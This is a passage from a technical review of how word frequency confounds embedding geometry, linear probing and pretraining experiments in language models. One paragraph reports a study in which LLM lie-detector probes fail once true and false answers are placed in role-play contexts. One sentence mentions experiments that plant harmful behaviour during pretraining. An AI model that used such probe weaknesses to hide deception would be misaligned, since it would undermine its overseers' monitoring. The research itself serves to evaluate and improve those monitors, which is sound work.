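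Their alternative explanation is attention, the operation that sets how much each token in a transformer draws on the others. Each token has a query vector and a key vector, and attention weights depend on the inner products of queries with keys. Godey and colleagues added the same vector to all the inputs of an untrained transformer layer, which sharpened attention, putting more weight on a few tokens. They then followed a BERT model through training and found that the average query and the average key drifted along the same line, in the same or opposite directions. This made their inner products larger in magnitude and attention sharper. If sharp attention helps prediction, training will favour such drifts whatever the word frequencies are. They could follow this in only one kind of model, because they knew of no speech or image transformers with published training checkpoints.

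In 2024, Anemily Machina and Robert Mercer disputed the claim that anisotropy is inherent to transformers, reporting that the larger models in Pythia, a family of open language models, have nearly isotropic embedding spaces. One such family is enough to refute the strong claim in the title of Godey and colleagues' paper, but not the weaker claim that attention can produce anisotropy.

*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) relates token frequency to how far each token's embedding moved around its average position over the later training checkpoints. In Pythia and SmolLM2 models, frequent tokens moved less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance. In two EuroBERT models, whose developers balanced the training data across languages, the correlations were −0.2 and 0.1. Bernas and colleagues treat the vectors as samples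 from a curved surface. If frequent tokens stay close to their average positions, the samples show little of the curvature, and the data look flatter than the surface is. They also found that the gradients, which determine how training changes the weights, were concentrated along a few directions estimated from the model's activations. These tests support their account of how training amplifies some directions, but they do not separate the effect of frequency from that of the architecture.

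Anisotropy and a frequency direction can have different causes. In the three-word example, the first coordinate makes the vectors anisotropic but is unrelated to frequency. If that coordinate instead ran from −1 for the rarest word to 1 for the most common, the vectors could have a mean cosine near 0 and still contain a frequency direction. Evidence that a large model's vectors are isotropic therefore does not rule out frequency effects.

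### Recent large models

Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, measured the input embeddings of six recent models, from 135 million to 671 billion parameters.

| Model | Mean cosine | Length of the mean vector |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 21.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.01 | 0.25 |

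Shravan writes that GPT-OSS-120B has about 60 times as much anisotropy as the next model, excluding SmolLM2. That figure compares the lengths of the mean vectors, which depend on the scale of the embeddings. Multiplying every vector in a model by 100 would make its mean vector 100 times as long without changing the angles between them. By mean cosine, GPT-OSS-120B is less anisotropic than Llama-3.2-1B, and the three largest models all have mean cosines of 0.05 or less.

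Input embeddings are only the first step of a model, so low values there are weak evidence about later layers. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that word representations are anisotropic in both BERT and Llama, and that vectors of words in the same sentence grew more alike in the deeper layers of some of its modified Llama models. Neither paper's anisotropy measurements include word frequency, so they do not show whether a frequency direction persists in the largest models.

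### Removing or reshaping the frequency direction

Whitening goes further than removing a few components. It subtracts the mean, rotates the vectors onto their principal components and rescales each component to the same variance. Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024), in *Zipfian Whitening*, point out that ordinary whitening counts each vocabulary word once, so rare words dominate the average. If one word at position 10 on a line makes up 90% of a text and nine rare words at position 0 make up the rest, the mean over the vocabulary is 1, but the mean over the text is 9. Zipfian whitening weights each word by its frequency, so it uses the mean of 9.

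With GloVe vectors, the score on a sentence similarity test was 46.2 before processing, 52.2 after ordinary whitening, 54.3 after Mu and Viswanath's method and 66.9 after Zipfian whitening. Zipfian whitening keeps frequency information in the vectors' lengths. The weighted average lies among the common words, so common words end up with short vectors and rare words with long ones. Rare words therefore count for more when a sentence's vector is the average of its words' vectors. Yokoi and colleagues designed the method for tables with one vector per word. Hidden states collected from running text already include common words more often, so Yokoi and colleagues expect the unweighted version to work well there.

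Yokoi and colleagues also tested whether measures of how evenly word vectors are spread predict performance on the sentence task. Across original and processed sets of word vectors, the ordinary mean cosine had a rank correlation of 0.04 with the score, while a frequency-weighted measure had one of 0.83. Many conclusions about the harm of anisotropy rely on the ordinary measure, so they may need checking.

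*Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) changes the training targets instead. Normally, the target at each position gives all its weight to the correct token. Syntactic smoothing shares some of that weight among tokens with similar grammatical roles, so the model also learns about a rare verb from positions where other verbs occur. The paper measures frequency bias on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, by comparing the model's accuracy when the grammatical sentence has the more common words with its accuracy when that sentence has the rarer ones. This gap reached 13.7 percentage points in standard models. Smoothing reduced both the gap and the anisotropy in a small model trained on about 10 million words. However, smoothing moves a rare word's vector towards the average for its part of speech, which may help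 with grammar but adds nothing about the word's meaning.

It is unclear whether lower anisotropy helps on other tasks. The same paper reviews studies in which it improved results on sentence comparison and multilingual tests. In others, lower anisotropy brought no consistent gain on language-understanding tasks, or higher anisotropy seemed to help group texts by meaning. Bernas and colleagues cite work showing that spreading vectors perfectly evenly can conflict with linear classification, which works best when each class forms a tight cluster.

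### Subtracting the averages of two word groups

A common way to find a concept's direction is to average the vectors for words or texts that express the concept, then subtract the average for a comparison group. The subtraction cancels anything the two groups share, including the mean vector. It cancels the frequency component only if the two groups are equally common.

Suppose the first coordinate now records frequency, with 4 for common words and 1 for rare ones. A group of rare words about heat averages (1, 2, 0), and a comparison group of common, neutral words averages (4, 0, 0). The difference is (−3, 2, 0). Frequency accounts for 9/13 of its squared length, or 69%, and temperature for the rest. Adding this vector to a hidden state would make the output more about heat, but it could also push the model towards rare words in general. A classifier based on this vector might label rare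 words as hot whatever they mean.

The amount of frequency information in such a vector probably depends on where in the model researchers compute it. Static word vectors and output vectors have the clearest frequency directions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT base's final hidden states were almost perpendicular to b before the model added it, but Puccetti and colleagues found coordinates that track frequency in the model's earlier layers. Deleting the top components from the difference is risky because they may also carry part of the concept.

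The same problem affects comparisons between concepts. If a group of rare words about music averages (1, 0, 2), subtracting the same neutral group gives (−3, 0, 2). Heat and music are perpendicular in this example, yet the cosine between their estimated directions is 9/13, or about 0.69. A researcher could conclude that the model treats the two concepts as related, when the similarity comes only from both groups of words being rare.

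## Probing studies that control for frequency

Linear probes can also pick up word frequency instead of a concept. Suppose a researcher collects 100 words that express a concept and 100 that do not, and 80 words in the first group but only 20 in the second are common. A probe could then classify 80 words in each group correctly, for 80% accuracy, using only word frequency.

A probe may also do better on common words because the model encodes the concept better for them. Merullo and colleagues found a correlation between frequency and linearity, which suggests that this happens for factual relations. The overall score cannot show whether the difference comes from a flaw in the test or a property of the model. The table shows three invented probes that all score 80% on the 200 words. Accuracy within each frequency band is the average of the accuracies on positive and negative examples.

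| What the probe relies on | All 200 words | Common words | Rare words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency only | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| The concept, encoded equally well for all words | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The concept, encoded better for common words | 80% | 90% | 70% |

Researchers can test whether a probe relies on frequency instead of the concept by comparing positive and negative examples of the same frequency, separately for common and rare words. If it does, accuracy falls to 50% in both bands. If the model encodes the concept better for common words, accuracy stays above 50% but differs between the bands. Each band needs its own probe, because a probe trained mostly on common words may do worse on rare ones for that reason alone. Most studies use other controls, which answer narrower questions.

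### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with enough capacity can memorise the right answer for each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's accuracy could come from this:

1. Train a probe on the real task, such as labelling each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech.
2. Give every distinct word a random label from the same 45. If "dog" gets the label for adverbs, it keeps that label wherever it appears.
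3. Train a probe of the same design on the random labels. It can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its label.
4. Subtract the accuracy on the random labels from the accuracy on the real task. Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity.

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, the non-transformer model that Ethayarajh also examined.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
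|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes label parts of speech about equally well, but the large neural network can also memorise random labels almost as well. Comparing layers by accuracy alone can mislead in the same way. Linear probes on ELMo's second layer were 0.6 points less accurate than those on the first but 5.4 points more selective, perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify each word. Later work such as *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) still follows this advice, using a simple linear probe alongside a non-linear one to find words' base forms and inflections in newer models.

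Control tasks do not detect a frequency confound. Their random labels are unrelated to frequency, so a rule that uses only frequency gets about 50% on a control task with two labels. In the 200-word example, this rule would score 80% on the real task, so its selectivity would be about 30 points, higher than that of the linear probe in the table. High selectivity rules out memorisation but does not show which property of the words the probe relies on.

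### Matching words and regressing frequency out

Matching on frequency removes the confound directly, but it discards data. The 200 words include only 20 rare positive examples and 20 common negative ones, so a set with equal numbers of all four kinds has at most 80 words. Matching may also create differences in other properties, such as word length or number of meanings.

Regression can control for frequency without discarding data. The researcher fits a line that predicts the probe's score from each word's log frequency, subtracts the prediction, and tests whether the remainder still separates the classes. The control is only as good as the line's fit and the frequency counts. It can also remove some of the concept signal, because some concepts are more common in text than others.

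*Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States* (Andric, 2025) started with brain recordings of 12 people listening to stories. A regression predicted the brain activity for each word from the word's log frequency, its part of speech, and how much it changed a GPT model's embedding of the text. Andric then extracted axes from these predictions and mapped a language model's hidden states onto them.

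In Andric's study, one axis separated words for living things from other words. The gap between the two groups was 0.53 standard deviations after Andric regressed out frequency, word length and surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives a word in its context), and 0.70 in a matched set of 330 words. Another axis correlated with log frequency at 0.51. After the same regression, its effect fell to 0.13 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

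Log frequency was one of the inputs to the regression, so a frequency axis was likely to appear whatever the brain recordings contained. When Andric dropped that input and rebuilt the axes, the new frequency axis correlated with the original at only 0.19. Andric therefore describes the axis as supervised, meaning it came from the features supplied. Researchers can apply the same check to any direction derived from a list of word properties.

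Frequency can also explain results based on a model's output probabilities. Some researchers use surprisal to predict how novel a metaphor seems to people. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (Momen and Zarrieß, 2026) compares surprisal with word frequency on 15,155 metaphorical words that people had rated for novelty. The study uses Pythia because its training order is public, which makes it possible to count how often each word had appeared by any point in training.

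| Pythia with 70 million parameters | After 128 steps | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal and novelty | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Surprisal and rarity in the training data | 0.95 | about 0.60 |

By the end of training, rarity in the training data correlated with novelty at 0.63, more strongly than surprisal did at any stage. Surprisal predicted novelty best at the checkpoint where it was nearly identical to rarity, so choosing the checkpoint with the strongest result would also have maximized the confound.

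The published correlations allow a rough estimate of what surprisal adds. If s is surprisal, n is novelty and f is rarity, the correlation between surprisal and novelty with rarity held constant is

r(s, n | f) = [r(s, n) − r(s, f) · r(n, f)] / √[(1 − r(s, f)²)(1 − r(n, f)²)]

With the values at the end of training, this gives (0.45 − 0.60 × 0.63) / 0.62, or about 0.12. The adjustment may be too strong, since people may find a metaphor novel partly because it uses a rare word.

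Momen and Zarrieß also found that rarity in a general English word list predicted novelty about as well as counts from Pythia's training data (0.66 compared with 0.63). This supports using general lists for models whose training data is private, at least for ordinary words.

### Reversing the correlation

A stronger test is to fit the probe on data with the confound reversed. Suppose 80 of the positive training examples are now rare words and 80 of the negative ones are common. A probe that relies on frequency would learn that rare words express the concept and classify only 20% of the original words correctly, whereas one that relies on the concept would keep its score.

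Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, controlled for sentence probability, which depends partly on word frequency. They studied 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. One of their main tests was BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair are almost identical, but only one is grammatical, such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". Their probe was the difference between the average hidden states of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

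Models usually give grammatical sentences a higher probability, so a probe might detect probability instead of grammar. Li and Kim refitted each probe on grammatical sentences from the least probable 20% and ungrammatical ones from the most probable 20%, then tested it on a different set of sentences. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.19 percentage points in any model, and in some models it rose, by up to 6.12 points. Refitting with a stronger correlation between probability and grammaticality also made little difference. However, successful English probes in the five strongest models averaged only 66.6% accuracy to begin with, so a loss of three points is nearly a fifth of their margin over guessing.

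Li and Kim also fitted probes at the word just before a sentence becomes ungrammatical. The two sentences in a pair may already use different words by then, so a probe that relied on word choice could succeed there. These probes scored within three points of probes trained on shuffled labels. Together with the reversal, this makes it unlikely that probability or word choice explains the results. But most BLiMP sentences use common words, so the experiments provide little evidence about grammar in sentences made of rare words.

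### True statements and likely statements

Similarly, a probe for truth could instead detect which words often appear together in training data. "The city of Paris is in France" is true, but "Paris" and "France" also often appear together. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) found that the truth of such statements about cities correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2 70B gave them. The correlation was 0.95 for statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

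Adding "not" reverses the relationship between a statement's probability and its truth. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although "France" makes the statement false. For negated statements, the correlation was −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for Spanish words.

Marks and Tegmark then trained probes on 10,000 texts that state no facts and end in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These probes classified the Spanish statements accurately but did worse than chance on sets where truth and probability are negatively correlated. Probes trained on true and false statements transferred much better in the two larger models, and training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer further. The models therefore seem to represent something about truth beyond probability.

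Marks and Tegmark's steering results are less clear. They added probe directions to the hidden states of false Spanish statements in LLaMA-2 13B and measured how far the model's judgement moved from "false" to "true". The direction from the likely and unlikely texts moved it 70% of the way, compared with 85% for the direction from city statements and their negations. They suggest that the first direction had this effect because truth and probability are so closely correlated for the Spanish statements. Steering can therefore appear to work with a direction for the wrong concept.

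Later truth probes vary widely in how well they do on such tests. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B example questions with wrong answers, which made a wrong answer to the next question more probable than the right one. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one. Existing probes scored from 0.40, worse than guessing, to 1.00. Two trained on plain statements and their negations scored 0.98 and 1.00.

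A probe that passes tests for known confounds may still track an unknown one. Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether probes tracked likelihood, the beliefs of a role the model was playing, or obedience to instructions. One probe scored almost perfectly on all three tests in Google's Gemma 4 31B. But its AUROC was only 0.17 when they placed true and false answers in a context where the model played someone with false beliefs.

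### Removing the frequency direction

Researchers can also subtract the frequency direction from a concept vector. If θ is the concept vector and φ is the frequency direction, the cleaned vector is

θ′ = θ − [(θ · φ) / (φ · φ)] φ

In the earlier example with rare words about heat, the concept vector was (−3, 2, 0) and frequency was the first coordinate. With φ = (1, 0, 0), the cleaned vector is (0, 2, 0), which contains only temperature.

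The result depends on how accurately φ is estimated. Suppose a researcher estimates φ by comparing common and rare words, but the common words also happen to be slightly warmer in meaning, so the estimate is (3, 1, 0). The cleaned vector is then (−0.9, 2.7, 0), and frequency still accounts for 10% of its squared length.

Li and Kim used this formula to test whether their grammar directions instead represented how natural a sentence sounds. They removed the average of 26 vectors for other properties, such as plausibility, vividness and factual truth, and the probes worked about as well as before. To check the method, they also removed the average of 26 vectors taken from other grammar probes, which reduced accuracy to chance.

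However, a model may have more than one frequency direction. Andric steered TinyLlama, a small language model, with the frequency axis from the brain recordings and with the difference between the average vectors of 50 common and 50 rare words. Both changed how common the output words were, yet the two directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.01. A steering vector with no component along one of them could still push the output towards rare words through the other.

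### Probes for facts about famous people

For people and places, the confound is fame. Far more has been written about physicists who won a Nobel Prize than about those who did not, so a probe trained to separate the two groups could do well by detecting famous names, even if the model did not encode who won.

Across 22 models, *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.70 between an entity's Wikipedia page views and the log probability of its name. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) found that entity counts in the Dolma corpus also correlated strongly with popularity on Wikipedia.

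How easily a probe can detect a name's popularity depends on the model. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) trained probes to separate real names from invented ones, and the probes worked in every model family tested. In Bielik and PLLuM, two families adapted to Polish, the average correlations between the probes' scores for real names and the names' popularity were 0.28 to 0.57. In Gemma 4 and Qwen3, the correlations were at most 0.11.

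*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) compared the names of well-known people, little-known real people, and invented people to separate the model's familiarity with a name from how the name looks. A measure of how dispersed the model's activations were distinguished well-known athletes from invented ones with scores of 0.94 to 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. It also distinguished little-known real people from invented ones, with scores of 0.70 to 0.82, although the model should be unfamiliar with both. Some of the signal may therefore come from the names themselves. The signal remained in a comparison of well-known people with little-known real people, which avoids this problem.

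The familiarity signal was also near its maximum in models that knew very little. By a strict standard, the smallest Bielik model gave correct answers for none of 42 well-known athletes, and the largest for 19. A probe for any fact about these athletes could therefore succeed by detecting fame alone. A researcher could avoid this by comparing Nobel-winning physicists with equally famous ones who never won.

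### When frequency changes the representation

Some studies hold the concept fixed and vary only frequency to test whether frequency changes the encoding itself. Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026) did this with the word "up" in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models*. They trained probes to separate "up" as a preposition from other words in the same sentences, and every probe was more than 94% accurate on held-out examples. They then applied the probes to "up" in phrases such as "pick up", using 4,081 phrases for OLMo 3 7B. Because the word is always "up", its frequency cannot explain differences in probe scores between phrases.

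Houghton and colleagues measured both how often each phrase occurs and how predictable "up" is after the verb. The two can differ greatly. If "up" follows one verb in 900 of its 1,000 occurrences and another in 900 of its 100,000, the phrases are equally frequent, but "up" is far more predictable after the first verb. The study put both measures in one regression to estimate the effect of each while controlling for the other.

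The probe's score fell as phrases became more frequent and as "up" became more predictable, in OLMo 3 7B and in three smaller models trained on 150 million tokens. The probes were then retrained on examples that included words such as "cup" and "puppy", where the letters "up" have no separate meaning, to check whether the scores fell only because "up" means something different in common phrases. The frequency effect remained in all four models. The predictability effect remained in OLMo 3 7B but disappeared in one of the small models and reversed in another.

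Houghton and colleagues conclude that models store common phrases as units, as people seem to do. The scores show that the vector for "up" changes in common phrases, but it could change for other reasons, such as containing more information about the verb.

Here, a linear probe worked less well at higher frequency, the opposite of the pattern for factual relations. *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2021) similarly reported that a linear probe on BERT identified words less accurately the more often they had appeared in the training data. The paper suggests that the vectors of common words are more spread out. A common word appears in many contexts, which may help a model learn facts about it but also make its hidden states more varied. The effect of frequency on a probe may therefore depend on what the probe has to identify.

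*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) is a comparable test of models' behaviour. It regenerates all 67 sets of BLiMP with common, rare and very rare nouns, verbs and adjectives, with 1,000 sentence pairs per set in each frequency band. The very rare words occur less than about once in six million words. Both sentences in a pair use words from the same band, so frequency is closely matched between the right and wrong answers, and any change between bands reflects how well the model handles rare words.

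All the models gave steadily lower probabilities to sentences with rarer words, but their preference for the grammatical sentence hardly weakened. In seven models without chat training, accuracy was between 76% and 79% on the common band and 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points lower on the very rare band.

Accuracy fell mostly on sentences that require knowledge of a particular word. For example, a model has to know that "lug" can be passive and "loll" cannot, which it can learn only from text that uses those verbs. Accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly on agreement between a noun and its verb, which depends on word endings that thousands of words share. This fits the word-vector theories, in which many related words support a general pattern but a rare word's position is noisy.

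FreqBLiMP estimates frequency from a general word list, so its frequency bands may not match each model's training data exactly. It also measures which sentence a model prefers, not whether the model's hidden states encode grammar linearly. Fitting Li and Kim's probes separately on each of FreqBLiMP's three bands would test for linear encoding directly.

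## Experiments that change real pretraining data

Researchers have to change the training data and train again to find out whether frequency causes a difference in what a model learns. Probing studies can compare words of equal frequency, but they don't change the data.

Frequent facts differ from rare ones in many other ways. Text about a common fact uses many wordings, whereas a rare fact may appear in one sentence that several websites copied. Common facts are often older, so writers have had longer to mention them, and they connect to more other facts. Any of these differences could make a fact's count correlate with a model's accuracy or with linearity.

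Kandpal and colleagues trained a second model without the documents relevant to some of their questions, but that model also trained for 30% fewer steps. Most other experiments edit only a short stretch of training or a small share of the text.

### Replacing documents partway through training

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, replaced documents instead of deleting them, so the amount of training stayed the same. They used OLMo 2 models with about one and seven billion parameters. To suppress learning, they did the following:

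1. Choose facts that the model learned at a particular checkpoint. The model must get the fact wrong at every earlier checkpoint and right at every one from there until much later in training.
2. Search the batch of data just before that checkpoint for documents that mention both the subject and the object.
3. Replace each of these with an unrelated document from the next batch, almost always of exactly the same length.
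4. Return to the checkpoint before the batch and repeat the training on the edited data.

The facts came from 12 relations, such as country to capital and person to the language they spoke. Nadkarni and colleagues counted the model as correct if it ranked the right answer first in a list of possible answers. Their baseline always chose the relation's most common answer. Training twice on identical data gave different results, which they attribute to how the computation runs across many processors, so they trained five times in each condition, including on the original data.

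They edited two stretches of training for each model. The table shows the range of results.

| Change to the data | Documents replaced | Result for the chosen facts |
|---|---|---|
| Remove documents that mention both subject and object | 0.5–4.7% | Accuracy falls but stays 31 to 67 points above the baseline |
| Remove every document that mentions either one | 17–44% | The model does not learn the facts |
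| Add documents that mention both | 1.3–9.9% | Accuracy rises well above the baseline but does not reach 100% |

The last row concerns facts that the model originally learned one batch later. Nadkarni and colleagues moved the relevant documents forward to see whether the model would learn the facts sooner.

Accuracy on all other facts hardly changed, so the edits did not make the model better or worse overall. In another test, the replacement documents expressed the same relation for other pairs, for example by giving the capital of a different country. This reduced accuracy about as much as unrelated documents did, so the model needed text about the specific pair. Together, these results are good evidence that co-occurrence, or something else in the same documents, causes part of a model's factual accuracy.

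Removing the co-occurrences did not prevent learning, but they were removed only from the most recent data. The edit covered 500 of the smaller model's first 2,000 steps in one case and 150 of the larger model's first 3,150 in another. Earlier batches still contained the same pairs, and the model may already have been close to the right answer.

Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that models may also learn from chains of documents that link two entities through other entities, or from pairs of similar terms. This resembles the word-vector theories, in which a word's vector depends on all the words that occur near it. Removing every mention also cuts these links, which could be why it suppressed learning completely. However, the test is imprecise because it replaced between 28% and 53% of the tokens.

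The study also gives evidence on how well co-occurrence measures how often text states a fact. Nadkarni and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge samples of the matching documents. It judged that most were on the right topic, but that only a fraction contained enough information to answer the question. Its judgements agreed only moderately with a human annotator's. If the documents that Merullo and colleagues counted are similar, a relation with 2,000 co-occurrences per pair may have far fewer statements of each fact.

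All the edits came early in training. At about 2.1 million tokens per step, the smaller model had processed about 6 billion tokens by step 3,000, whereas the first checkpoint that Merullo and colleagues tested came after 41 billion. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about rare facts that a model learns late.

### Swapping pronouns

Nadkarni and colleagues also changed individual words while leaving the rest of each document alone. They tested the models on pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun's gender, such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and the same sentence with "he." The model has to work out which person the pronoun refers to. They measured gender bias as the model's accuracy when the pronoun fits the stereotype for the profession minus its accuracy when the pronoun does not.

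They chose pairs in which the model got only the stereotypical version right. They then swapped the stereotypical pronouns for those of the opposite gender in training documents that mentioned the relevant professions. This changed less than 1% of the tokens and reduced the bias in both models, for both male- and female-stereotyped professions. Stella Biderman and colleagues had found a similar effect in 2023 when they swapped pronouns late in the training of Pythia models.

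This is a cleaner test of co-occurrence than replacing documents, because the topic, length and wording stay almost the same. But the samples were small, with 18 to 91 sentence pairs per group. Nadkarni and colleagues also did not check whether a pronoun in a training document referred to the person with that profession, so the result is about which words appear together, not what the documents say about each profession.

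### Exam questions without a subject and object

Many questions have no pair of names to search for, so for three sets of multiple-choice questions, Nadkarni and colleagues searched for each question together with its correct answer. They used BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with a query. They replaced the 1,000 best matches for each question, and in a separate experiment added matching documents. Always choosing the same option would score 25% to 28%.

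| Model | Questions | Original data | Matches removed | Original data | Matches added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | MMLU (57 subjects) | 89.8% | 76.0% | 21.3% | 29.1% |
| 1B | OpenBookQA (science) | 88.7% | 70.2% | 15.2% | 22.7% |
| 1B | SciQ (science) | 89.8% | 48.3% | 20.4% | 47.1% |
| 7B | MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| 7B | OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 14.9% | 34.5% |
| 7B | SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 11.9% | 59.4% |

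The two columns for the original data differ because the first covers questions the model had just learned and the second covers questions it had not yet learned. This selection matters for the smallest gains, because when a model's accuracy is below chance, almost any disturbance could move it up towards chance. The smaller model's rise from 15.2% to 22.7% on OpenBookQA is therefore weak evidence that the added documents taught it anything. Rises to more than 45% are much harder to explain this way.

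A second search method, which compares learned embeddings of questions and documents, had smaller effects in every case, and GPT-5 judged fewer of its matches relevant. Better matches thus produced larger effects, which supports the view that the information in the documents causes the change.

### Setting the exact frequency of a verb

Researchers who train a model from scratch can set how often a word appears in its training data. Wei, Garrette and colleagues (*Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, 2021) did this for 60 verbs in BERT models trained on English Wikipedia. They tested whether BERT chose the verb form that agrees with the subject, such as "adds" instead of "add" after "the section". Many test sentences combined random nouns and verbs, so the subject was the only clue to the correct form.

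With ordinary training data, BERT made errors on 2.2% of these nonsense sentences when the correct verb form was at least 16 times as common as the other form, and on 62.5% when the other form was at least 16 times as common. But a verb form that is common in absolute terms also tends to be common relative to its alternative, so this comparison could not separate the effects of absolute and relative frequency.

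To separate the effect of a verb form's own frequency from the effect of the other form's frequency, Wei and colleagues removed every sentence containing any of the 60 verbs and then put back a chosen number. In one experiment, the singular and plural forms appeared equally often, from 1 to 10,000 times each. Errors fell steadily as the count rose. In another, the count of one form stayed at 100 or 1,000 while the count of the other varied from 1 to 10,000. Errors on the first form rose as the other became more common. The changes affected less than 1% of the training set, so differences in the total amount of data are unlikely to explain the results.

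Wei and colleagues also used a probe to predict whether a verb was singular or plural from BERT's final vector for that verb. They trained the probe on 331 other verbs and tested it on the 60 verbs. They used a second probe to test whether BERT had identified the subject as singular or plural.

- **Equal counts for both forms.** The verb probe made fewer errors as the verbs became more common. The two probes' errors together roughly matched BERT's own error rate, which suggests that BERT often failed on rare verbs because it had not encoded whether they were singular or plural.
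- **Unequal counts.** The verb probe's accuracy did not depend on how common the competing form was, even though BERT's errors did. BERT's vectors contained the information, but it still tended to produce the more common form.

The second pattern resembles the earlier example of the obscure bassoonist, where a model favours the common answer even though it contains information about the rare one. Frequency can therefore affect a model's answers with or without affecting how well its vectors encode the concept, and we can't distinguish these cases from accuracy alone.

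BERT could also apply the agreement rule to subjects and verbs that had never appeared together in training. On nonsense sentences, its error rate was 17.6% for these pairs and 15.6% for pairs that had appeared together.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, report a related effect from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). They changed how often competing sentence patterns, such as "donated the books to the library" and "donated the library the books", appeared in the fine-tuning data, and the model's preferences between them shifted in the predicted direction.

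### Repetition and forgetting

In these experiments, repeating a fact more often generally helps models learn it, but they also forget. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about invented people, places and events, such as a government of Mars, into the pretraining data of OLMo models. Because the facts were invented, the models could not have seen them before. Each passage appeared as ten identical copies 100 training steps apart, ten paraphrases at the same spacing, or a single copy.

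They then tracked the log probability that the model gave to the right words in 1,800 test sentences. Some sentences repeated the passage exactly, some paraphrased it, and some required the model to combine several of its statements. The probability jumped soon after each exposure and then declined until the next one. Knowledge accumulated only when some of the gain from one exposure remained at the next.

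The decline followed a simple pattern. If R is the share of the gain that remains, then between steps t₁ and t₂ after the last exposure

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a · log(t₂/t₁)

The constant a measures how fast the model forgets. A model loses as much of its original gain between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, although the formula is logarithmic.

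Identical copies produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases, but the model usually forgot them faster. For example, at the midpoint of the checkpoints studied, the forgetting rate a for exact wording was 0.25 after identical copies and 0.21 after paraphrases. About 2,000 steps after the start, the two methods had similar results. With paraphrases, the model also did nearly as well on reworded test sentences as on exact ones. The effect of ten exposures to a fact can therefore depend on how the text varies, which a plain co-occurrence count doesn't measure.

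The larger model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one, but checkpoints trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than those trained on 170 billion. Chang and colleagues suggest that larger corpora help mainly because they repeat a wider range of facts often enough for models to learn them.

They propose a "learnability threshold", the longest interval between exposures at which a model can still accumulate a fact. If the interval is longer, the model loses each gain before the next exposure and never learns the fact, however long training lasts. They estimated the threshold by extending the fitted line to where R reaches zero. They warn that the true threshold probably differs between kinds of facts, partly because related facts may help a model learn.

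This threshold differs from Merullo and colleagues' threshold, which is a total count that they claim holds throughout pretraining. A pair that appears 2,000 times in 41 billion tokens recurs about every 20 million tokens, while one that appears 2,000 times in 2 trillion tokens recurs about every billion. By Chang and colleagues' account, the model should learn the first pair much better, but by Merullo and colleagues' account, both pairs are about equally likely to fit a linear map. Both accounts could be right, because a relation might keep its linear form while the model forgets individual facts. An experiment could test this by inserting invented pairs the same number of times but at different intervals, then fitting LREs.

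### Ten experiments in one training run

Such tests are expensive if each needs its own training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, ran ten experiments in a single training run of an OLMo 2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens. The experiments covered subjects including mathematical reasoning, memorisation and attacks that plant harmful behaviour, and together they changed 1.8% of the tokens.

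One experiment varied the frequency of invented facts during training to find how many exposures a model needs to learn them. Every 1,000 steps, an algorithm measured the facts' probability under the model and adjusted how often they appeared in later data. At the end of training, the probability was 0.05, close to the target of 0.08 but too low for reliable recall, and the model answered 25% of questions about the facts correctly without examples in the prompt.

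The method depends on the experiments not affecting one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies in their single run, and a separate test that continued training from existing checkpoints showed negligible interactions. Experiments on linear structure may be harder to keep independent. If a relation's direction depends on many related words, changing how often city names appear in one experiment could affect another experiment on countries.

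### Estimating causes without retraining

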